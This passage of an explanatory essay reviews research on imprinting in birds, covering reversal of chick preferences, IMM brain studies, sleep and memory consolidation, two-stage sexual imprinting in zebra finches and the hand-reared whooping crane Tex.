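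A chick kept in darkness has no object to learn by sight, yet T3 in its brain falls, the balance of its GABA receptors shifts, and by day 4 two hours of training no longer produce a preference. This is much better evidence for an internal clock than Hess's curve, and it puts the closing time days later than he did. It doesn't quite rule out a role for experience, because the chick can still hear and feel things in the dark, and a lack of stimulation may itself affect the brain.

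The clock may never close the period completely. Smith and Nott's chicks began to follow an object at 10 days, and the day-4 chicks in Japan had only two hours with theirs. Age may mainly increase the amount of exposure a chick needs. To find out, an experimenter could keep chicks in darkness until day 4, 8 or 12, give some of them two hours with an object and others three days, and then offer all of them a choice. If three days were enough at every age, the clock would only slow imprinting. If three days were not enough for the day-12 chicks, there would be something close to the critical period that Lorenz and Hess proposed, although it would end more than a week later than either of them thought.

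## From the 1960s: whether a bond can be replaced, and how the brain stores it

Lorenz's gosling kept seeing people while it lived with the turkey hen, so it never lost contact with its first object. In the late 1960s, Salzen and Meyer removed the first object. As Bolhuis describes, they hung a coloured ball in each chick's home cage for three days, then let the chick choose between that ball and one of a different colour. The chicks preferred the ball they knew. Salzen and Meyer then replaced it with the other ball for three more days, and the chicks came to prefer the second one. Some chicks went from green to blue and others from blue to green, so a general liking for one colour can't explain the change.

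This refutes the strong form of Lorenz's claim, that a bird never transfers its attachment to a second object. The cage probably mattered, because a chick free to leave would have avoided the strange ball.

Kent found in 1987 that chicks also switch between live hens. After three days with one hen they preferred her to a stranger, and after three days with another hen they preferred the second. They lost their preference for a familiar hen after four hours away from her. A preference for a red box over a blue cylinder can last two days, but those objects are much easier to tell apart than two hens. McCabe mentions that chicks can tell a stuffed jungle fowl from another with similar plumage after four 50-minute sessions with the first. Kent's chicks may have forgotten what distinguished their own hen while remaining just as attracted to hens in general.

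### The first preference comes back

In 1981 Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment with the balls and saw the same reversal. They then isolated the chicks for three days and tested them again. The chicks had gone back to preferring the first ball.

The chicks had learned nothing more about the first ball during those three days. If they preferred it because they remembered it, the memory had survived both the time with the second ball and the time alone. McCabe points out that the chicks may instead have forgotten both balls and fallen back on a bias towards one of the colours. Chicks with a slight inborn liking for blue, for example, would seem to remember a blue first ball even if they had forgotten it.

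In a 1990 study, Bolhuis and Bateson gave chicks three days with one object, three days with another, and then three days with both together. When the objects differed only in colour, the chicks moved back towards the first but ended up with no significant preference. When the objects also differed in shape and pattern, the chicks again significantly preferred the first. This happened whichever object came first, whereas a bias towards one object would have drawn all the chicks to it.

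So the first memory can outlast the preference it produced. Bateson's competitive exclusion model predicts this, because in the model the first memory's weakened links can recover. It's less clear why the first preference returned more weakly when the two objects differed only in colour. The chicks may have treated the second object as a changed version of the first and updated a single memory instead of forming two.

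A chick that still remembers its first object can learn about others. Even after it has switched to a second object, it can imprint on a third.

### Strength, resistance and survival

People who call imprinting irreversible may mean any of three things. The first is the strength of the preference, which a preference score measures by how one-sided the chick's choice is in a test. The second is resistance to replacement, or how much of the preference remains after the chick has spent time with a different object. The third is survival of the old memory, or whether the brain still holds information about the first object even if the chick now chooses something else.

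In the ball experiments, three days with a second ball overcame the chicks' strong preference for the first, but the chicks still remembered the first ball. Bolhuis, following the psychologist Julian Jaynes, distinguishes a weak form of Lorenz's claim, which says only that the bird will not forget its first object. The evidence supports this weak form, at least over the days the experiments lasted.

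The chicks trained for 15 or 60 minutes had preferences that looked equally strong until they met another object, so the strength of a preference does not always predict its resistance to change. Half the chicks trained with a rotating red box and half with a rotating blue cylinder, while a recording of a hen's maternal call made the training more effective. The next day, half the chicks in each group spent 30 minutes with the object they had not seen before, without the call, while the rest stayed in the dark.

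Half an hour with the other object significantly reduced the preference only in the 15-minute group. The groups were small (probably nine or ten chicks each, judging from the published statistics), but the effect of the new object depended on how long the first exposure had lasted (p = 0.016).

One possible reason is that the longer exposure produced a more complete memory. Another is that chicks go through a brief phase in which they seek out new things. In 1974 Jackson and Bateson exposed chicks to a red or a yellow stimulus and then let them press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure, chicks worked to see the new colour. This preference was weaker after 30 minutes, and after 60 minutes they chose the familiar colour. If some of this interest lasted until the next day, the chicks exposed for 15 minutes might have paid more attention to the second object and learned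 more about it.

This phase would help a chick with a real mother. Once it knows one view of her, an interest in something slightly different would lead it to look at her from other angles. The chick also has to learn that these views belong to the same hen. Honey and Bateson trained chicks on two views of a model hen, alternating them either quickly or slowly. The chicks that saw them alternate quickly later took longer to learn to tell the views apart, as if they had grouped them together.

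### When the order of the objects matters

Whether a preference can be reversed can depend on which object the chick saw first. In 1988 Bolhuis and Trooster used a rotating red box and a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, matched for attractiveness. They exposed day-old chicks to one of the two, tested them, exposed them to the other object the next day and tested them again. Chicks that started with the box changed their preference significantly after seeing the fowl, but chicks that started with the fowl kept theirs after seeing the box. This was true even when the box group had shown the stronger preference in the first test.

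Bolhuis and Trooster proposed that a chick exposed first to the fowl has two reasons to stay with it: its memory of the fowl and an inborn preference for objects with a head and neck. A chick exposed first to the box has only its memory to keep it there, and the inborn preference draws it towards the fowl. This explanation also fits Kent's result, since the inborn preference would favour both of her hens.

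Boakes and Panter had already suggested in 1985 that imprinting was irreversible if the first object was a live hen. They gave chicks two days with either a hen or a moving toy windmill, then three days with a moving cup. The windmill chicks became attached to the cup as well, but the hen chicks did not. But a live hen also broods and calls to her chicks, so something other than her appearance may have protected the bond. Kent's chicks did give up one live hen for another, which suggests that the first hen prevents attachment only to things unlike a hen.

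A longer first exposure may also make a bond harder to replace. Hindman kept chicks with either another chick or a guinea pig for three weeks, then swapped the companions. The swap affected the chicks' preferences but did not reverse them.

Preferences can weaken even without a rival object. In *The power of innate*, chicks trained briefly on a box had a higher preference score ten minutes later than chicks trained on a stuffed fowl. Twenty-one hours after that test, the box group's score had dropped and the fowl group's had not, although the change over time fell just short of statistical significance. After more intensive training, the box group's drop was significant.

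### Six days of tracking

Most of these experiments tested chicks at a few moments. Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021) tracked chicks continuously for six days in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*. Each chick lived alone in an arena with a screen at either end, and an automated system recorded how long the chick spent near each screen. During imprinting, one screen showed a blue cube or a green hourglass. During testing, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed an unfamiliar one.

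In the first experiment, chicks saw their object for one day (14 hours), and the researchers then tested them for five days. On the first day of testing, chicks imprinted on green spent 65% of their time near the familiar object. Two days later they spent 52%, which was no preference. Chicks imprinted on blue averaged 62%, with no significant change over the five days. The green preference therefore started about as strong as the blue one but was less stable.

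In the second experiment, imprinting lasted 42 hours over three days, followed by three days of testing. The chicks now spent an average of 69% of their time near the familiar object, and neither colour group's preference changed significantly over time. Of the 32 chicks, 24 significantly preferred the familiar object, compared with 17 of 32 after the shorter exposure. Individuals still varied a good deal, and two chicks, both imprinted on green, significantly preferred the unfamiliar object.

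Chicks tend to respond more strongly to blue than to green, so Lemaire and colleagues concluded that inborn preferences influence a chick's choices while its memory is still settling. That's plausible, but the objects also differed in shape, so colour may not be the whole explanation. Each day of testing also exposed the chicks to the "unfamiliar" object, which by day 4 had been in the arena for two days. The green group's change may therefore have been a gradual switch to a new attachment, as with the two balls, rather than a fading of the old one.

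To test replacement directly, the researchers also gave chicks one day with a first object and two days with a second, then let them choose between the two. On average, the chicks spent 63% of their time near the second object, but only 10 of 31 significantly preferred it, while 3 preferred the first and 18 had no significant preference. The chicks had seen the second object both more recently and for twice as long, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

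Another group, which had also spent two days with a second object, chose between the first object and an unfamiliar one. All 17 chicks whose first object was blue still preferred it, and they spent 83% of their time near it. Those whose first object was green spent 42% of their time near it, which was not significantly different from chance. Some of the 83% probably reflects a liking for blue rather than memory. The chicks whose first object was green may still have remembered it, because an attractive alternative could have masked the memory.

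### Finding where the memory is

Behaviour alone can't show where a memory is stored or what happens to it when a chick changes its preference. In the 1960s Bateson, Horn and Rose began looking for changes in the chick's brain that were specific to learning during imprinting, and they found one in the forebrain. In 1979 Horn, McCabe and Bateson traced it to the IMM, the region where Aoki's group later studied GABA receptors. According to *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting*, the IMM makes up about 3% of the telencephalon, the largest part of the forebrain, so researchers can remove it or record from it without disturbing much else.

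Cells make RNA when they become more active in producing proteins, so the researchers gave chicks radioactively labelled uracil, a building block of RNA, and measured how much of it the cells had used. The more a chick had learned about its object, the more RNA the IMM had produced. McCabe reports that differences in what the chicks saw, how much they moved, or how aroused or motivated they were could not explain the increase.

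A correlation of this kind can still mislead, because chicks that learn well may have had different brains before training. McCabe explains how researchers use the variation between chicks to tell the two cases apart. They plot the brain measure against preference score, fit a line, and split the variance of the trained chicks into two parts:

variance in trained chicks = ρ² × variance in trained chicks + scatter around the line

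Here ρ is the correlation between the brain measure and the preference score. As an invented example, suppose the amount of some protein has a variance of 4 in untrained chicks and correlates with preference score at 0.6 in trained chicks, so ρ² is 0.36. If learning changed the amount of protein, it added variation to what was already there. The variance around the regression line should then still be about 4, and the total variance should rise to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or 6.25. If the protein only marks which chicks are good learners, training has not changed it, so the total variance should stay at 4 and the variance around the line should fall to 4 × 0.64, or 2.56.

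McCabe and Horn applied this approach to Fos, a protein that cells make soon after being active. After an hour of training, chicks with higher preference scores had more Fos-containing cells in the IMM. The total variance was higher than in untrained chicks and the scatter was not significantly lower, so the increase probably came from learning. Other molecules, including a small RNA called gga-miR-130b-3p, seem to reflect a chick's ability to learn instead.

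Lesion experiments gave more direct evidence. Removing the IMM from both sides of the brain before training prevents chicks from imprinting on an artificial object. These chicks can still learn to tell two visual stimuli apart, so the operation does not simply make them unable to see or learn. Blocking NMDA receptors in the IMM also prevents imprinting, with no detectable effect on vision or movement.

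Experimenters have also created a preference by stimulating the IMM directly. They sent electrical pulses into it for a total of five hours, at 1.5 per second in some chicks and 4.5 per second in others. They then put each chick in the middle of a two-metre track, with a light flashing 1.5 times per second at one end and an otherwise identical light flashing 4.5 times per second at the other. Chicks approached the light that matched the rate of their stimulation. Stimulating two other visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect. A pattern of activity in the IMM can therefore make a chick approach a matching object, even when the pattern comes from an electrode instead of the chick's eyes.

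### The two sides and a second store

The chick needs its IMM to learn, but not always to remember. *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* notes that removing the IMM on both sides of the brain less than three hours after training disrupts the memory. A second store, which Horn and his colleagues called S′, starts to work four to six hours after training, and by 26 hours it can support the preference without the IMM.

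The researchers discovered S′ by removing the two sides of the IMM at different times. In one group of chicks, they removed the right side shortly after training and the left side about a day later. These chicks no longer recognised their object after the second operation. In the other group, they reversed the order, and the chicks still recognised their object.

| First operation, soon after training | Second operation, about a day later | Preference afterwards |
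|---|---|---|
| Right IMM removed | Left IMM removed | Lost |
| Left IMM removed | Right IMM removed | Kept |

Both groups had lost the whole IMM by the end, so the difference must come from what happened between the operations. The right IMM seems necessary for forming S′. When only the left IMM remained, it held the memory and S′ did not form. In an intact chick, the left IMM would therefore hold the memory while the right helped to form S′ outside the IMM.

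Honey and colleagues used lesions to produce chicks with and without S′, and found that S′ does more than hold a spare copy of the memory. The left IMM was enough for a chick to remember its imprinting object, but it needed S′ to group different stimuli together, as when a chick learns that two views belong to one hen.

Nobody has established where S′ is. Researchers have found candidates by looking for regions that become active when chicks recall their object. In *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, the IMM and two connected regions, NMm and NCL, were clearly active when chicks retrieved the memory but much less active while chicks were forming it. NMm and NCL also take part in imprinting on sounds, and the chicks could hear the scanner, so some of the activity may have been a response to noise. Activity during recall also doesn't prove that a region stores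 the memory. A better test would be to remove the region from chicks that have S′ but no IMM and see whether they still recognise their object.

The experiments that revealed S′ trained chicks on a single object, so they can't show whether a replaced first preference survives there while the IMM follows the newer object. The closest evidence comes from chicks that imprinted on a box or cylinder and then lived with other chicks for nine hours. Their preference for the object weakened, and cells in the left IMM responded to it less. McCabe's two reviews differ on the right IMM. The 2026 review reports a greater response to the original object, which might mean that the right side keeps a memory of it. The 2019 review instead mentions a greater response to a new stimulus, which would not indicate such a memory.

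### Unstable responses and sleep

The day after training, more places in the IMM respond to the imprinting object than in untrained chicks, and the number responding to an alternative object does not increase. In recordings made during and after training, responses to the object increased within about two to four hours, fell almost to their starting level by about eight hours, and then rose to two or three times the starting level by about 24 hours. Researchers who tracked individual cells for about 20 hours found that some responded to the object at one time and not at another.

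This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory, in which cells that are active together strengthen their connections (Hebb's rule) and so form a lasting group. If so, the response should build up steadily, and the cells in the group should fire together more often. Recordings showed no significant increase in how closely neighbouring cells' firing matched. But one computer model that uses Hebb's rule also went through an unstable phase early in training, while the strengthening and weakening of its connections were reaching a balance. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence against a simple Hebbian group than against Hebb's rule itself.

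Physical changes continue during these hours. About six and a half hours after training begins, the contact areas of some synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, are larger in the left IMM. By 11 hours that side has more NMDA receptors, and later still it has more of the proteins that help hold cells together. A chick can have a clear preference ten minutes after training, long before its brain has finished storing the memory.

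Jackson, McCabe and colleagues showed in 2008 that sleep affects this process. They trained chicks on a rotating red box for two one-hour periods and divided them into two groups. From 5 to 11 hours after training began, one group rested in darkness. The other was also in darkness, but the running wheel turned slowly for a minute at a random time in every half hour, which prevented sustained sleep. The groups then swapped conditions for another six hours. At the end, each chick chose between the red box and a blue cylinder.

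The chicks that rested first had a mean preference score of 84.8. Those disturbed first had a mean of 56.2, which did not differ significantly from no preference. Both groups had the same amount of rest and disturbance, so the timing made the difference. Tiredness can't explain the result, since the chicks disturbed first had six hours of rest just before the test, while those that rested first had just been disturbed.

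The brain recordings matched the behaviour. In the chicks that rested first, about twice as many cells responded to the red box at the end as in the first test after training began. In the other group, the number had fallen back to about its earlier level. Responses to the blue cylinder hardly changed in either group.

The chicks in this experiment spent two hours with their object, yet those disturbed at the wrong time had no measurable preference the next day. In other experiments, 15 minutes with a box produced a preference that lasted two days. The comparison is rough, because the procedures differed and the chicks in the sleep study had undergone brain surgery, but it suggests that the hours after exposure can matter as much as the length of the exposure.

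Nicol and McCabe followed this up in 2014 with chicks whose mean score had risen from 39.8 before training to 73.0 afterwards. They disturbed all the chicks for six hours after training. During the first three hours, some also received weak electrical stimulation through electrodes in the skull, at 0.75 or 6 cycles per second. The lower frequency is typical of deep sleep, and the higher one is close to a rhythm that had become more prominent when chicks rested after training. In later tests, the mean score had fallen to 64.1 in chicks without stimulation but was 73.2 in those stimulated at either frequency.

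The unstimulated chicks' preference had weakened but was still well above its starting value of 39.8. In the 2008 experiment the preference seemed to disappear, but the memory may have remained. Those chicks had only one choice test, about 20 hours after training began. Cherfas and Scott's chicks had also seemed to give up their first ball, until another test three days later showed otherwise.

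## From the 1960s: sexual imprinting and its two stages

Lorenz's evidence that early companions determine whom a bird will court came from a single Muscovy drake. In the 1960s the zoologist Klaus Immelmann tested the idea on dozens of zebra finches, small Australian birds that breed year-round and can mate at three to four months old. He used cross-fostering, in which parents of another species rear the young, by putting zebra finch eggs or hatchlings into the nests of Bengalese finches, a domesticated Asian species that will generally feed the young of related finches.

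Immelmann (1975) describes the experiment in *The Influence of Early Experience Upon the Development of Social Behavior*. Once the young could look after themselves, he kept each one alone until it was mature. He then gave each male 12 half-hour tests with a choice between a zebra finch female and a Bengalese female, using different females each time and never one the male had grown up with.

All 68 zebra finch males preferred the Bengalese females. In the reverse experiment, 17 Bengalese males reared by zebra finches preferred zebra finches. The males had these preferences even though females of their own species usually showed strong sexual interest in them, and sometimes approached as soon as a male entered the cage, while females of the foster parents' species mostly tried to get away.

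### Why the preference looked permanent

Immelmann then tried to change the preference. He put five of the zebra finch males into aviaries with several zebra finch females and one Bengalese female, and all five paired with the Bengalese. He kept nine others among 15 to 50 zebra finches for between 3 and 34 months, where they could not see or hear any Bengalese finches. When he tested them again, they preferred Bengalese females as strongly as before.

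Immelmann shut another 14 males in soundproof rooms, each with one zebra finch female. Most eventually accepted her, built nests and fed their young normally. Some lived like this for almost four years and raised up to nine broods. When given a choice afterwards, they still preferred Bengalese finches. Immelmann called the preference "absolutely irreversible" after about the 40th day of life, and noted that it had lasted well beyond a wild zebra finch's life expectancy.

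He recognised that courtship during testing might have fixed the preference, because all these males had courted Bengalese females in the 12 choice tests before they lived with zebra finches. To find out, he moved 14 more foster-reared males straight into aviaries of zebra finches, at various ages before maturity, and tested them only afterwards. Of the seven moved before day 40, two courted only zebra finches and five courted both species. The seven moved at day 40 or later all preferred Bengalese finches.

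The result shows that living among zebra finches after day 40 did not undo the preference. It is weaker evidence about what a first courtship with a zebra finch would do, because there were only seven birds and their time in the aviary varied from 7 to 122 days. Zebra finches don't begin to court until about day 60, so a male that moved in at day 40 and left a week later would have been too young to court anyone there.

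### How sexual imprinting differs from filial imprinting

A chick learns what to follow within its first few days and uses the knowledge at once. To find out when a zebra finch learns what to court, Immelmann let zebra finch parents hatch and begin rearing their own young, then moved the nestlings to Bengalese foster parents. Males he moved before day 15 later courted Bengalese females, and those he moved after day 20 courted only zebra finches. Between those ages, the results varied from bird to bird. Together with the aviary experiment, these results put the sensitive period at roughly day 15 to day 40. At least 20 days therefore pass between the end of learning and the first courtship.

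The kind of contact matters too. A chick will imprint on a box that does nothing for it, but Immelmann concluded that young zebra finches learn from whoever feeds them. He had reared 34 of them with Bengalese foster parents in cages from which they could see zebra finches all around them, and they became just as attached to Bengalese finches as birds reared out of sight of their own species.

He also thought the timing suited the way these birds live. Zebra finches nest in mixed colonies with similar species and breed at irregular times, so they have to form pairs quickly. A male that already knows what a female of his species looks like can start courting without delay.

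Lorenz had assumed that the experience that starts a chick following an object also determines its later choice of mate. Bolhuis describes a 1980 experiment in which Vidal tested this on domestic cockerels. He exposed them to an artificial object for 15 days, starting on day 1, day 16 or day 31, then kept them alone until they were five months old. The two groups exposed earlier became attached to the object as a companion but did not prefer it sexually as adults. The group exposed last showed a strong sexual preference for it, despite having shown no significant filial preference.

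This is good evidence that a sexual preference is not just a filial preference that continues into adulthood. The last group had also seen the object most recently, which may have helped, but forgetting can't explain why the birds with no filial attachment were the ones that courted it.

An older experiment seems to contradict Vidal's. In 1962 Bambridge imprinted day-old chicks on one of two objects and gave them daily injections of testosterone from day 5. By days 19 and 20 the chicks were directing sexual behaviour almost exclusively at the object they had imprinted on. But the testosterone brought on sexual behaviour months early, before the filial attachment had faded, as it usually has by the time a normal chicken begins courtship.

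### Forty minutes against seven months

In 1991 two research groups found that a zebra finch's preference could change after all. Immelmann, Pröve and colleagues had Bengalese finches rear zebra finch males until day 35, 40 or 50, then isolated the males until day 100 (*Influence of adult courtship experience on the development of sexual preferences*, 1991). About half the males took two choice tests between a Bengalese finch female and a zebra finch female. All the males then spent seven months breeding with a zebra finch.

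Breeding changed the preferences of males that had not taken the early tests, but the tests suppressed this change in the males that had taken them. The results were the same 7 to 12 months later, so the new preferences were as durable as the old ones. *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches* (Bischof and Clayton, 1991) adds that each early test lasted 20 minutes and that more than half of the tested males kept their preference for Bengalese finches. In these birds, 40 minutes of courtship had affected preference more than seven months of breeding.

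Kruijt and Meeuwissen found much the same. They left zebra finch males with Bengalese foster parents for 40 days, and later let them breed with a zebra finch female for three months. Males that went straight from isolation to breeding shifted their preference clearly towards zebra finches. According to Bolhuis, males that took a series of choice tests before breeding also shifted somewhat, but still preferred Bengalese finches at the end.

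These results probably explain why the preferences of Immelmann's earlier birds had seemed unchangeable. Each bird had spent six hours in choice tests before he tried to alter its preference, so measuring the preference had also helped to fix it. During those tests the males could see both a zebra finch female and a Bengalese female, but they courted the Bengalese, which suggests that courting a female does more to fix the preference than seeing her.

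### Two females, in either order

It was unclear whether the early tests worked because they were the male's first courtship, or whether any later meeting with a Bengalese female would have had the same effect. The males had also spent far longer with zebra finches than with Bengalese finches, which made the two kinds of experience hard to compare.

Bischof and Clayton dealt with both problems by giving every male a week with a female of each species and varying only the order. Half of their zebra finch males grew up with zebra finches and half with Bengalese finches. All lived alone from day 40 to day 100. Each male then spent seven days with a female of one species, three days alone, and seven days with a female of the other. After another week alone, he had three 20-minute choice tests with females he had never met. The Bengalese females in these tests had grown up with zebra finches,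 so they responded to the males' courtship instead of fleeing from it.

A male zebra finch sings as he courts, and the researchers counted his song phrases:

score = phrases sung to the zebra finch female ÷ phrases sung to both females

This scale runs from 0, for a male that sings only to the Bengalese female, to 1, for one that sings only to the zebra finch. The preference score for chicks measures loyalty to whatever the bird already knows, but this scale measures preference for the zebra finch, so a male loyal to his Bengalese foster parents scores close to 0.

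| Reared by | First female | Second female | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra finches | Bengalese | Zebra finch | 0.96 |
| Zebra finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese | 1.00 |
| Bengalese finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese | 0.48 |
| Bengalese finches | Bengalese | Zebra finch | 0.15 |

The order in which the males met the two females made a large difference to the foster-reared males, but no significant difference to those reared by their own species. Foster-reared males that met a Bengalese female first went on preferring Bengalese finches, despite a week with a zebra finch afterwards. Those that met a zebra finch first and a Bengalese female second scored much higher. If the latest experience had counted most, the scores would have been reversed.

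Of the ten males in that group, four preferred zebra finches, four preferred Bengalese finches and two had no clear preference, so the mean of 0.48 reflects opposing preferences more than indifference. As an invented example, four scores of 0.95, four of 0.05 and two of 0.40 would give the same mean, along with the standard deviation of 0.43 that Bischof and Clayton reported. Meeting a zebra finch first had therefore replaced the early preference in some males and left it in place in others.

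### Why brothers differed

To find out why, Bischof and Clayton put eleven more males through the same sequence (Bengalese foster parents, then a zebra finch female, then a Bengalese) and observed them throughout. Six of them ended up preferring Bengalese finches and two preferred zebra finches.

How much the foster parents fed a male seemed to matter. Four of the clutches contained more than one male, and in all four the brother that begged more and received more food later leaned more towards Bengalese finches. With so few clutches, this is only suggestive. If each comparison involved just two brothers, this result would happen by chance about once in 16 times. The researchers found no such relationship across all the males, perhaps because the clutches differed in size.

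The more a male sang to the zebra finch female in the first week, the more strongly he preferred zebra finches later (a correlation of 0.65). Nothing he did with the Bengalese female in the second week predicted his preference. Singing may have strengthened the new preference, but a male that already leaned towards zebra finches would also have sung to her more, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

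The males' preference between the two species was much the same whether they were choosing between the two females they had lived with or between strangers. They had learned about a species, as Lorenz believed, and not only about one partner.

### Acquisition and consolidation

The researchers concluded that sexual imprinting has two stages. During acquisition, a young bird that still depends on its parents learns what the birds around it look like. During consolidation, which begins when the bird first shows sexual behaviour, that knowledge becomes linked to courtship and the preference becomes stable. If the first female a male courts resembles his parents, his early preference holds from then on, but if she doesn't, a new preference can replace it.

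A male finch forms the learned representation weeks before the drive to court appears, and consolidation binds the two together. Before consolidation, the bird already has a preference, since foster-reared males court Bengalese females when first offered a choice, but experience can still redirect it.

The two-stage account also fits Lorenz's drake, since greylags were within reach when he first came into breeding condition. If the drake had first courted a Muscovy, his preference might have changed.

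Oetting, Proeve and Bischof (1995), in *Sexual imprinting as a two-stage process*, found that a male doesn't need a female to consolidate his preference. They used the same rearing schedule, with 40 days with Bengalese foster parents and 60 in isolation, but cut the meetings to one hour with a zebra finch and, three days later, one hour with a Bengalese. The males that had access to a nestbox for 24 hours on day 99 developed an exclusive preference for Bengalese finches.

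A nestbox doesn't look like either species, so the males couldn't have learned from it whom to court. It seems to have aroused them sexually when the only image they had to guide them was that of their foster parents. On this reading, consolidation fixes whatever representation is strongest when the sexual drive becomes active. A female present then can change the outcome because the male learns about her while his preference is being fixed.

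Other results from the same experiment support a role for arousal. The zebra finch female had more influence on males that were more aroused when they met her, judging by their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone and by displacement activities, which are out-of-place actions agitated animals perform. How much the foster parents had fed a male was again related to his later preference. Arousal may also explain why two 20-minute tests had such a large effect. A male that has lived alone for two months is probably more excited by his first 20 minutes with a female than by a day in the middle of a seven-month partnership.

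### Females take longer

Female zebra finches don't sing, so their preferences are harder to measure. Immelmann had tested only eight females across both species, and five of them spent more time near males of their foster parents' species. Oetting and Bischof (1996), in *Sexual Imprinting in Female Zebra Finches*, tested 31 females reared by Bengalese finches. Every ten seconds, they recorded whether a female was perching near either of two males and whether she was facing him. One-way mirrors kept the males from seeing her, so that she would choose by their looks rather than how keenly they courted.

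The females had an hour with one male at day 100, and two of the three groups had an hour with a male of the other species at day 104. After a first round of tests, all the females spent four months without seeing another bird, then took a second round. They then lived with a male for a week and took a third. The scale again runs from 0 for Bengalese finches to 1 for zebra finches.

| Males met at about day 100 | Soon afterwards | After four months alone | After a week with another male |
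|---|---|---|---|
| Bengalese only | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Bengalese, then zebra finch | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Zebra finch, then Bengalese | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Females that had met only a Bengalese male preferred Bengalese finches, and still did after a later week with a zebra finch. Those that had met both had no clear preference, whichever male came first. The first meeting had not protected their early preference against the second, as it had in males, so Oetting and Bischof concluded that consolidation happens in females too but takes more than one meeting. They suggested that a female may also need information about a male's territory or nest, which she can't get from an hour in a bare cage.

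The evidence for a second stage is weaker in females than in males. By the final week, the females were nearly nine months old, and Oetting and Bischof accept that age alone might have made them harder to influence. The females had also gained experience from six choice tests, each with a male of both species in view. Their scores could still change, too. After four months alone, all nine remaining females in the group that had met a zebra finch first had moved back towards Bengalese finches, and most of them shifted again after a week with a male. Isolation may have changed the balance between two memories without erasing either. Similarly, chicks in the ball experiments returned to their first ball after three days alone.

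### A bias towards the bird's own species

In Bischof and Clayton's experiment, an unfamiliar first female could redirect the preferences of males reared by Bengalese finches but had almost no effect on males reared by zebra finches. They took this as a sign of an own-species bias, meaning that a preference becomes stable more easily when it is for the bird's own species. Immelmann had already argued for such a bias. When he gave young zebra finches one foster parent of each species, 17 of 21 males preferred zebra finches and only 3 preferred Bengalese finches. The result was the same whether the zebra finch was the mother or the father.

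Carel ten Cate repeated the experiment with mixed pairs and observed the parents. As Bolhuis reports, the zebra finch parent spent much more time interacting with the young than the Bengalese parent did. When ten Cate reduced those interactions, for example by putting the zebra finch parent behind wire mesh, the young males' later preferences shifted towards Bengalese finches. The apparent bias might therefore come from the parents' behaviour rather than from anything inborn in the young.

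Siblings can have a similar effect. Immelmann had found none, but in 1983 Kruijt, ten Cate and Meeuwissen showed that the effect depends on the number of siblings. Males that grew up with Bengalese parents and at most one zebra finch sibling courted only Bengalese females. With two to four zebra finch siblings, many directed some of their song at zebra finches, and a few preferred them.

Bolhuis concluded that there is no need to assume an inborn bias in zebra finch males. Bischof and Clayton's result doesn't settle the question, because the zebra finch parents in their study may also have been more attentive than the Bengalese foster parents. A decisive test would have to match the amount of feeding and contact between the two species of parents, then see whether zebra finch males reared by their own species are still harder to redirect.

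### What isolation does to the first encounter

All the two-stage experiments kept young birds alone from about day 40 to day 100. In a colony, by contrast, a young male is surrounded by siblings and neighbours when he begins to court. Bischof and Clayton warned that the isolation may have exaggerated the impact of the first encounter. In normal life, a preference may become stable through several encounters, including some with siblings. They thought the isolation revealed an existing process rather than creating a new one.

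A small experiment by Immelmann gives some idea of what happens without isolation. He reared four males with Bengalese finches and then kept them with a female of each species until day 90. All four first courted between day 61 and day 67, and they courted only the Bengalese. When both kinds of female are available, a male courts the kind he already prefers, and this confirms his preference. The second stage can be seen only when an experimenter arranges for the first female to be of the species he doesn't prefer.

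### Quail that prefer a slight difference

The finch experiments offered a choice between two species, but Patrick Bateson gave Japanese quail a choice among members of their own. In *Preferences for cousins in Japanese quail* (Bateson, 1982), he reported that quail of both sexes, reared with their siblings, later preferred first cousins of the opposite sex to siblings, even siblings they had never met. They also preferred first cousins to more distantly related or unrelated birds, so they didn't simply prefer the most familiar type. Quail that he paired with first cousins also laid fertile eggs sooner than those paired with siblings or distant relations.

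Bolhuis and colleagues found something similar in domestic hens. They reared females in small groups with one male, removed him when the birds were about three months old, and tested the females five days later. The females spent more time with an unfamiliar male of his strain than with him or with a male of a strain they had never seen.

These birds seem to learn a standard early in life and prefer mates that differ slightly from it. In *Avoiding Inbreeding and Incest*, Bateson suggested that a quail learns what its close kin look like and can then recognise strangers that resemble them. He argued that this preference balances the costs of mating with close relatives against the costs of mating with birds that are too different.

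That explanation may not extend to animals in general. De Boer, Vega-Trejo and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic evidence that animals rarely avoid inbreeding*, combined 677 results from 139 experiments and found little sign that animals usually avoid relatives as mates. The quail may still have been avoiding relatives. Their preference also doesn't conflict with the finches' preference for their foster species, since the finches had to choose between a zebra finch and a Bengalese and were never offered a female that was only slightly unfamiliar.

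## From the 1970s: birds attached to humans and objects

Lorenz's jackdaw had a normal drive to court, but it courted people. From the 1970s such misdirected courtship became a practical problem, because conservationists were raising endangered birds by hand and needed them to breed with one another. They had too few birds to run many controlled experiments, so much of the evidence consists of case histories. But they followed individuals for years, and the birds they released, unlike laboratory chicks, had to find food and mates for themselves.

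### A crane that courted people

Tex, a female whooping crane, hatched at the San Antonio Zoo in 1967, when the last wild flock of her species numbered 48. According to Journey North's *Dancing With the Cranes*, an educational web page, her keepers raised her by hand because of health problems, and she didn't meet another whooping crane until she was nearly adult. Staff at the Patuxent research centre in Maryland then spent years trying to pair her with a male called Canus, but she directed her courtship displays at her keepers instead and never laid an egg.

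In 1975 Tex moved to the International Crane Foundation in Wisconsin, where co-founder George Archibald courted her. He lived beside her for several months in 1976 and copied the dance that cranes perform before breeding. The next spring, aged ten, she laid her first egg. With artificial insemination she later produced a fertile egg, but the chick died just before hatching. Her only successful hatch was in June 1982, according to the foundation's *Honoring Gee Whiz a Father of Whooping Crane Conservation* (2021). A raccoon killed Tex that season, but her son Gee Whiz sired 178 cranes before he died in 2021, according to the Associated Press.

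This story comes from the people involved and from popular accounts, and it involves only one male crane, Canus, whom Tex may simply have disliked. But wild whooping cranes first lay at about five, so immaturity probably doesn't explain her years without eggs. She could breed, but only with a partner she would court, and time with her own species had not changed whom she would court.

### Two kakapo with different preferences

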